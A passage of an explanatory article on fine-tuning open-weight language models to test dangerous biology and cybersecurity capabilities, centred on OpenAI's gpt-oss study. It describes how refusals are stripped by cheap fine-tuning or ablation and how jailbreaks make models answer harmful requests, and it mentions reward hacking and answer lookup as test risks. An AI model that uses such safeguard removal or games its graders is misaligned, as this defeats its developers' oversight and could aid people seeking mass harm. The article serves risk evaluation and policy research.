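# Fine-tuning open-weight language models to test their dangerous capabilities, and the risk of releasing the results

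## Why would a safety tester make a model more dangerous?

A language model is a program that produces text, computer code or other output in reply to a request. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, for example to draft legal documents or to answer questions about weapons that the developer trained it to decline.

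To find out how much harm such a model could help someone do, a safety tester therefore trains a copy in the same way. The tester removes the copy's refusals, sometimes also trains it to be better at biology or at breaking into computers, and measures the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. Other groups had tried simpler versions since 2023.

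### Weights and release

Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a range of options. At the closed end, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers retrain a model through the API without giving them the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but that term usually implies that the training code and data are published too, and most developers of open-weight models keep those private.

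In practice, releasing a model means publishing a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at 116.8 billion parameters and its file at about 65 gigabytes. The file fits on a laptop's drive, and the model runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

Developers have good reasons to publish model weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes, for example, that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs, and outside researchers can inspect it. Open-weight models are also no longer far behind the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

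### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. It costs far less than the original training because the model starts with what it has already learned.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers to requests. For each example, the training software checks how probable the model made each successive word of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable next time. The model picks up the tone and layout of the examples quickly, but how good its answers are depends on the examples.

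In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. RL doesn't need example answers, so the model may find solutions that nobody showed it. It will also learn whatever the grader actually rewards, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

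### Will not and cannot

Models learn to refuse requests through the same process. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company collected hostile requests with safe replies for the model to imitate, then ran reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. This training changes which answers the model gives but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned earlier.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean that the model will not answer or that it cannot. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused the questions, so treating that zero as ignorance would have been a serious mistake. To find out which explanation is right, testers use refusal removal, which means fine-tuning or otherwise modifying the model so that it answers requests it was trained to decline. If the score stays low afterwards, the model lacks the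 skill. Testers then use capability training, which trains the model in the domain itself, to see how far an attacker could supply that skill. OpenAI calls the two together malicious fine-tuning.

### The argument for testing a modified copy

The case rests on three premises, one of which is that anyone who holds the weights can change them cheaply. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that renting the computers to train the largest Llama 2 model would cost roughly $3 million to $6 million. They used a version without refusals, which its makers had produced for about $200.

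Another is that no one can undo a release. A developer can stop offering the file and ask hosting sites to take it down, but copies remain on private machines and their owners can pass them on. The developer also doesn't see what people do with the model on their own hardware, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out. A company with a closed model can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither add protections to gpt-oss after release nor revoke access. Testing can therefore prevent harm only if it happens before release.

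The premise that some attackers will modify the model is harder to document. People certainly remove refusals. Gopal and colleagues report that "uncensored" versions of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared within two days of its release. In 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 listings for such models on one hosting site. But the number of listings doesn't show who uses the models or why, and capability training takes more skill and money than removing refusals. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users have neither the ability nor the motive but worry about a few highly motivated ones, and a few may be enough when the possible harm is a pandemic.

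If the premises hold, testing the released version fails to measure what a hostile user could do with the model, because that user would first remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues criticize recent open-weight releases on these grounds, citing the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 models, which estimated possible harms by how often the model declined unsafe requests. A refusal rate is still useful for predicting how the model will respond to ordinary users who never modify the weights, but it provides very little information about what someone who does modify them could do.

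The argument for testing modified copies doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into the modifications, and OpenAI's own standard is only "a reasonable range" of feasible ones. Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, either. Attackers have also bypassed the safeguards on API models, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights could modify them as freely as those of an open model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025.

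### Proxy evaluations, uplift and dual use

It would be irresponsible to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen by letting someone make one, so testers use proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests whose scores they take as a sign of a dangerous ability. A biology proxy might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, a contest puzzle in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers always have to infer the real danger from these scores. For example, a model may find the error in a written procedure even if a beginner with its advice could not carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

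Testers most want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task over the tools they already had. Measuring this requires human participants, so in an uplift study one group attempts the task with the model and another attempts it with, say, only a web browser. The result is the difference in how often the two groups succeed.

Most of the abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. Dual use also complicates testing. Wallace and colleagues note that someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or security work may raise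 its dangerous abilities without intending any harm.

### Who does this, and for what purpose

A developer can test its own model before release, when the result can still affect whether the model is released. It has full knowledge of the model and the best tools for training it, but it also has a stake in the result. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold.

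Outsiders can test a model that is already public. This is too late to stop that release, but their findings can warn defenders or influence the next release. Outsiders usually have less computing power than the developer, so if their fine-tuned model performs poorly, the cause may be the model itself or a lack of computing power.

Some researchers are more interested in what training adds in a domain than in the particular model. They might test whether training a model on virology papers makes it better at virology, which requires weights they can alter. As a small part of their work, Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training their refusal-free model further on published virology papers, and they report no appreciable gain in accuracy or capability. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay on an online forum, objects that this claim was added only in a revised version of the paper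 and that the paper contains no experiment comparing the model before and after this training. Even if the claim is correct, one $20 run is weak evidence of what a well-funded attempt would achieve.

### Two studies from 2023

The method grew out of work on Llama 2, which Meta had put through extensive safety training before release. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested how well that training would survive fine-tuning. They undid it in all three sizes of the model with less than $200 and one graphics processor. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful instructions on two benchmarks, while keeping its general ability on two others. They argued that evaluating the risk from fine-tuning should be a core part of assessing any release of weights. Refusal benchmarks measure only whether a model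 will answer a harmful question, however, and it may still answer badly.

Gopal and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two biosecurity organisations, tested what a model without refusals would give someone with bad intentions. They gathered 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and told them to pose as bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The team chose that virus because present-day immunity would probably stop it from spreading. Participants were to question the ordinary Llama 2 and the modified version side by side, and to make their malicious purpose plain. Eleven of the 17 made only overt requests, as instructed.

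Participants were deliberately open about their malicious intent because the study was about future models. The ordinary Llama 2 was expected to refuse nearly all openly malicious requests, so it could stand in for a later model with near-perfect safeguards. The modified version would show what happens to those safeguards once the weights are public. The ordinary model did almost always refuse, and the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant collected all the information needed for any route to the virus in one to three hours, though one came very close. All but one found the modified model much more helpful. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards at release. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, should be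 liable for catastrophes that follow.

Critics objected that the study had no group working with the internet alone. *Propaganda or Science* points out that the researchers compiled their marking checklist from online resources and scientific papers. An expert could evidently find the information without a model, and nobody had measured how much of it a non-expert would find with a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* also finds no evidence of added risk in the study, because it lacked that comparison. It cites two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding such information, though the models tested were much weaker than today's.

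Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that the model makes information easier to find and understand, which affects what people attempt, and that they were not claiming it supplied facts unavailable elsewhere. The essay replies that this is a prediction about future models, that an experiment on Llama 2 adds little to it, and that someone could have made the same argument about search engines.

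The critics are right that the experiment does not establish uplift. Participants consulted both models and searched the web, so the design cannot separate what each contributed or show what participants would have managed without a model. The experiment does support a narrower claim, that the refusals a developer reports at release can be missing from the copy an attacker uses. The case for testing modified models depends only on this narrower claim.

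## How does a fine-tuning pipeline for a dangerous-capability test work?

Before training the modified copy, testers have to decide whom they are imitating and which tasks to use. Afterwards, they have to work out whether the score reflects the model's skill or a fault in the test. Weak training can hide a dangerous capability, and a leaked answer can make a harmless model look dangerous. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues went through nearly all these stages and explained most of their choices.

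### The imagined attacker

A tester who wants to know the worst case has to specify the attacker, because a student with one graphics processor and a company with thousands would get different results from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The exercise would make little sense without that last limit, because someone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one.

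*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use, host and modify AI models | Types prompts into existing services | Extends what the field thought possible |
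| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI's help | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | Number of people and how they divide the work | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access already at hand | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to buy what is missing | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
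| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Developers rarely describe the attacker in this much detail. Zhang read twelve developers' published safety policies. One company, Magic, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million. Others write of "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" attackers without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, have published almost nothing of the kind. When testers don't define the attacker, two laboratories can report scores for what seems to be the same danger while assuming attackers with very different means, and readers have no way to tell.

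Zhang works through two profiles. One is a radicalized microbiologist with graduate training who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with under $1,000 and several months to spend. This person already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning. The other is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million who want to finish within a week. They are competent at building software around AI models but know little about their target, so a test should measure how much faster they learn about it with the model.

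Neither profile reaches the tier at which an attacker can alter a model's weights, so these attackers would need a copy that someone else had modified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how they would get one. A professional team strips the safeguards and publishes the modified model, and ordinary users download it. A test that assumes the same attacker trains the model and does the harm can miss the more worrying combination, in which a beginner uses a model that experts trained at great expense.

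It is hard to say which budget is realistic. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights. This is the cautious choice because nobody can reverse the release, although the resulting score doesn't measure how many such attackers exist.

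### Which copy to train

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Testers want one close to the released version, because an earlier checkpoint may lack some of its abilities, but they also need time to act on their findings before the release. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint with capabilities similar to the final model's, and they warn that their figures therefore do not exactly match those in the model card.

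A test result may no longer apply if the developer changes the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues advise repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the later training stages, the model's tools or the release plan.

### Separating refusals from skill

Testers remove refusals and measure the effect before they train for skill. If they did both at once, they could not tell whether a higher score came from new ability or from a greater willingness to answer. Wallace and colleagues ran a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model maintained its performance on a general science benchmark. Throughout the study, they reported results for this version alongside those for the released model and the fully trained one.

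Testers run the general benchmark because removing refusals can damage a model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. A model that answers everything incoherently would be useless to an attacker, and a tester who accidentally produced one might conclude that the original model lacked the capability being tested.

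*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage in Meta's Llama 3 models. After supervised fine-tuning to remove refusals, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed, so a tester who used only those would have missed the drop. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly without further training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

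### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built their toolkit to combine compliance and skill in one number, and they measure each on a separate set of questions. They would have preferred to ask models realistic dangerous questions and compare the replies with experts' answers, but they knew of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one would itself be dangerous.

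For skill, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. As a further precaution, the software checks how probable the model considers each of the options A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and takes the most probable option as its answer. A model that was about to refuse still gets a score for what it knows. For compliance, the toolkit puts 1,111 open-ended harmful requests to the model, and another language model judges whether each reply complies. The measure is then:

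effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this number before and after someone removes the safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, but was higher for the 70-billion-parameter model because it complied more often even with its safeguards. Without safeguards, the product grew with model size, and so did the gap between the original and modified models. If every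 modified model had complied with 95% of requests, the product would have been about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

The gap widened because larger models have more knowledge, and refusals had masked it at nearly every size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that they did not test models built to resist fine-tuning.

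An example with invented figures shows how to read the measure.

| Version (invented figures) | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| After refusal removal | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| After capability training | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The product rises by 0.58, to more than ten times its starting value, and nearly all of the increase comes from compliance. Raising only compliance, from 0.10 to 0.97, would have brought the product to 0.58, while raising only accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.66, would have brought it to just 0.07. Saying that fine-tuning made the model ten times as knowledgeable would be misleading, because it now answers 66 questions in 100 correctly instead of 60.

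Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate hides differences between models. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a compliance rate of 0.30 scores 0.27, and so does a model with those figures reversed. An attacker who could fine-tune would much prefer the more accurate model, even though it refuses more often, because removing refusals is easier than adding knowledge.

Guessing also inflates the product. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% of the questions right, so at 95% compliance its "effective dangerous capability" would be 0.24. The largest Llama model's accuracy is 60 percentage points above chance, double the smallest model's 30.

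A more basic problem is that the two numbers come from different sets of questions. Suppose a model answers half the knowledge questions correctly and complies with half the harmful requests. The product is 0.25, but the share of harmful requests that get a correct answer could be anything from zero to one half, depending on whether the model refuses the ones it could have answered correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. They add in an online summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), that their small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do. Testers who use the product should therefore also publish both factors.

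### Tasks written by experts

A test of dangerous capabilities needs tasks that resemble the hard parts of a real attack, and usually only specialists know what those are. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. For one biology test in the gpt-oss study, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not online, then added errors for the model to diagnose. Without experts, testers tend to test facts that are easy to grade, and a high score is then weak evidence that the model could help with the steps where attackers get stuck.

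For studies in which people carry out real laboratory work, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends tasks that are, in order of importance, safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective. A task is resolving if almost nobody can complete it without AI, and segmented if testers can see which step a participant failed at. Both ideas also apply to tests without human participants. If the released model already scores 95%, the test can show little of what training adds, and if every version scores zero, it can't show small improvements. When a task is too hard as a whole, Zhang suggests giving the model, as hints, the subtasks that the imagined attacker could already do, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the attacker would need no help.

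Training for skill also requires expert material. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training sets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Their trained model therefore gives an upper estimate of what a novice could achieve alone, because it shows what a novice could do with an expert's product.

### Training method and tools

Supervised fine-tuning is often enough to remove refusals, as it was with Llama 2, but it can add skill only if somebody supplies good answers to train on. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those answers when the model's attempts are easy to grade. Capture-the-flag challenges are ideal because each submission is either right or wrong, whereas open-ended biology answers need a grader with a detailed marking scheme.

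Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using the same training software as for OpenAI's own reasoning models. For cybersecurity, they also checked whether supervised fine-tuning on a stronger internal model's successful solutions would help, and it did not. Trying both methods is worthwhile because an attacker might see a gain from one even if a tester saw none from the other.

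Testers must also decide which tools to include. A browser lets the model look things up, and a terminal lets it run commands and read the results. When testers include tools in reinforcement learning, the model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. The reward depends on how the whole attempt ends, so the model can learn when a search is worth making. Leaving tools out would understate the threat, since a real attacker would have them. But if every test includes a browser, a good score may reflect what is on the web more than what the model knows. Testers can run the same test with and without the browser to see how much the web and the model's own knowledge each contribute.

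### Stopping, final tests and leaked answers

A model trained for too long may start to memorize its training tasks, so that its scores on them keep rising while its performance on new tasks stalls or falls. To catch this, testers run the model at intervals on a validation set, a group of tasks kept out of training. They then keep the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that does best on it. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used a public benchmark called Cybench as the validation set, after dropping the challenges that overlapped with their other sets.

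The winning checkpoint's score on the validation set is still likely to overstate the model's skill, so testers shouldn't publish it as the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and that the validation set has 40 tasks. Luck alone would typically move each score by about 8 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 65% on average, which is 15 points too high. Successive checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real bias is usually smaller, but still upward. Testers avoid it by holding back a final set of tasks until they have made all their choices. In the gpt-oss study, this was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges.

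Testers should also refine prompts and tools before opening the final test set, to avoid tuning the setup to its questions. They can read failed attempts on other tasks to see whether the model lacked the skill or made a trivial mistake, such as getting the format of a command wrong, and then fix the causes of the trivial mistakes. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes a list of checks on whether results are meaningful and advice on allowing for ability that the testers failed to bring out.

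A model with a browser may find solutions online, because contest organisers and players often publish them. A model that does so has only shown that it can search, and real targets have no published solutions. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model list the websites that held solutions or source code for each challenge, repeated the search several times and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden text or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser. But blocking websites doesn't stop a model from using solutions it memorised during its original training, so tasks that have never appeared online are safer.

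### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also get more from a model without changing its weights by using inference-time methods, which spend more computing power when the model answers. In consensus, the model answers a question many times and the testers take the most common answer. In best-of-k selection, the model produces k possible next steps, and the model or another judge picks one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testers who leave these methods out may therefore substantially underestimate what the model can do.

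The simplest method is to try again. Testers measure its effect with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so its pass@5 is about 83%. Similarly, a model that refuses a request 90% of the time has a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten independent attempts.

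Real attempts are often not independent. A 30% average can hide large differences between tasks. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, pass@5 is still 30%. If it solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, pass@5 is just under 50%. Every attempt also comes from the same weights, so a model that makes an error in analyzing a program will probably make the same error again.

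Wallace and colleagues allow for this by replacing k in the formula with k^α, where an α below 1 means each additional attempt counts for less. With a success rate of 30% and an invented α of 0.5, pass@5 drops from 83% to 55%. They fitted this curve to their capture-the-flag results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional set. This estimate is fragile because the curve approaches 100% as attempts increase, which is only right if the model can eventually solve every task.

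Whether 367 attempts are realistic depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many when searching public source code for weaknesses on its own computers. On a live system, repeated failures might alert the defenders. An attacker must also be able to recognize success. Attackers can tell that a program works when it breaks into a computer, but a beginner with a hundred different laboratory procedures may not know which is correct. Zhang therefore argues that testers should choose between, say, pass@5 and pass@100 based on how much money and time their assumed attacker has.

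### Comparisons and uncertainty

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what others score on the same tasks. Comparing the trained model with models that are already public indicates how much risk the release would add. The comparison is fair only if all the models get similar treatment, which is expensive. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models they tested, and they acknowledge that this understates those models' worst-case capabilities. The error is on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. For biology, they also used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

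Model scores can also be compared with those of human experts, but "expert level" can mean several things. On one biology test in the gpt-oss study, the human baseline is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On another, it is the score from giving the answer most experts chose for each question, which can be higher than a typical expert's score. A model could therefore beat one kind of baseline and miss the other, even if it were equally skilled on both tests.

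Finally, testers have to report how far chance could have moved the result. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points in each direction, so a five-point lead over another model is weak evidence of a real difference. Wallace and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling their results many times and measuring how widely the recalculated scores vary. They label their cybersecurity intervals 95%, but their footnote describes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would cover only 90%.

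These intervals also leave out the uncertainty from training. A second run with different data or a different random seed might produce a stronger model, and resampling the first model's answers cannot measure how much stronger.

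## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity?

OpenAI fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, and judged that neither reached its "High" capability level. The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse the web. The cybersecurity version barely improved. Wallace and colleagues published the study on August 5, 2025, the same day as the gpt-oss model card, and kept the fine-tuned weights private. The results cover the models of that summer, and two of the rival models came out while OpenAI was still testing.

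### What would have counted as dangerous

OpenAI defines the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

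Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement. They thought it was far from High capability in that area, and it had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks. OpenAI ran its usual self-improvement tests, and its closed models o3 and o4-mini scored highest. On one test, in which models try to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, gpt-oss came within two percentage points of o4-mini.

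For biology and cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They first removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it to be more capable in each field. They expected it to improve in specific areas without a dramatic change in general ability, because it had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3. It had already judged o3 to be below High in both domains, so a version of gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 should be below High too. That inference depends on the earlier judgement being right and on the tests measuring the relevant capabilities. There was little room for error in biology, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

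In the biology comparison, the version of o3 without refusals represented what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

### The biology tests

The biology training combined public and in-house questions, material prepared with experts, web-browsing tasks and the examples for removing refusals. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues added training material for that skill. The model could use a browser throughout, since browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores on such tests.

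OpenAI reported four main tests. Its safety report on a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, still included all but the one that required long written answers.

| Test | What it asks | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% (experts' most common answers); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
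| ProtocolQA | Short answers on how to fix errors in published procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three rivals |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Lower | Significantly better than all three rivals |

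The tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders. Answering some of them would require tracking down a paper's author or knowing someone in the field. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents. It has not published them, so models can't have memorized the answers.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions. Each describes a common procedure containing a serious mistake, gives the failed result and asks how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is built on 52 of scientists' own unpublished procedures, and its errors involve physical steps that people learn by practice. The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure, but OpenAI used only one of the three to compare models with experts.

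Some of the human baselines are uncertain. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while in the model card OpenAI calls it the consensus of 19 scientists. The difference does not affect the result, because every model scored below even the median expert's 42%.

The TroubleshootingBench baseline comes from only twelve experts, so its 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores. The benchmark has 52 questions, so a score of about one third has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

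### How much the biology version improved

The model improved most clearly on the long written answers. The released version refused these questions and scored zero, but its score rose above the expert baseline during fine-tuning. On the tacit-knowledge test, the fine-tuned model beat the 80th-percentile expert but fell short of the 80% that experts' most common answers would score. It stayed below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, even though some of its training targeted this kind of problem.

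The model was therefore better at assembling written knowledge than at working out why an experiment had failed. That matters for the threat OpenAI had in mind, since a novice in a laboratory needs help when something goes wrong. The comparison with experts on written answers may also overstate the model's ability, because another model graded those answers against a detailed marking scheme, which may favour long answers that cover every point.

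Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. The released model refused often only on the written-answer test, so removing refusals helped mainly there. The rest of the improvement came from browsing and, to a smaller extent, from better biology skills. An attacker can remove refusals and add a browser for much less than the study's seven-figure budget, so most of the measured gain may be available to people with far fewer resources.

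Consensus, or taking the most common of many answers, did not raise the model's scores on the tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions.

On the tacit-knowledge test, the fine-tuned model's one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's model card, which covers a slightly different version of gpt-oss, ranks o3 first. A small change in the model or chance could easily reverse such a narrow lead.

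### Comparison with other open-weight models

Even if gpt-oss was below High, its release could have given attackers capabilities that existing open-weight models lacked. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on three of the four main tests at least one of the others scored nearly as well.

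TroubleshootingBench was the exception, with both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss doing significantly better than the rivals, so the advantage cannot have come from malicious fine-tuning alone. The model is also unlikely to have looked up the answers, because the procedures were not online. This result is the study's best evidence that releasing gpt-oss would add some biological capability to what was already available, though the model still scored below the expert baseline.

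The rival open-weight models had no browser and no malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally decline. They tried to estimate the effect of the missing browser by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1 model. The released gpt-oss without a browser is a more even comparison, and on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well or better.

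Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. In the original abstract, they write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, they instead write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from release was limited. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

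### Outside biology tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from new biotechnologies, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. The tests cover work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, troubleshooting in virology, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

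The virology test normally includes laboratory photographs, which gpt-oss cannot process, so every model answered only the 101 questions that don't require them. Human experts average 22% on the original test, but the text-only questions may be easier or harder than the rest, so that figure is not a proper baseline for them.

SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to the model card, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better on SecureBio's tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. This is slightly less favourable to gpt-oss than the average scores on the four automated tests, where it looked about equal to o3. Multiple-choice tests may miss differences that appear when a model has to develop a plan over many steps.

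SecureBio chose DeepSeek R1-0528 because it was the strongest open-weight model at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, so OpenAI ran its own comparisons with gpt-oss and found the two models competitive on biology. OpenAI had also been unsure how well the browsing software worked with DeepSeek's model. The claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's own later comparisons with these two new models.

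### The comparison with o4-mini

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. It also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. If these measures reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology, an attacker might have been able to restore it.

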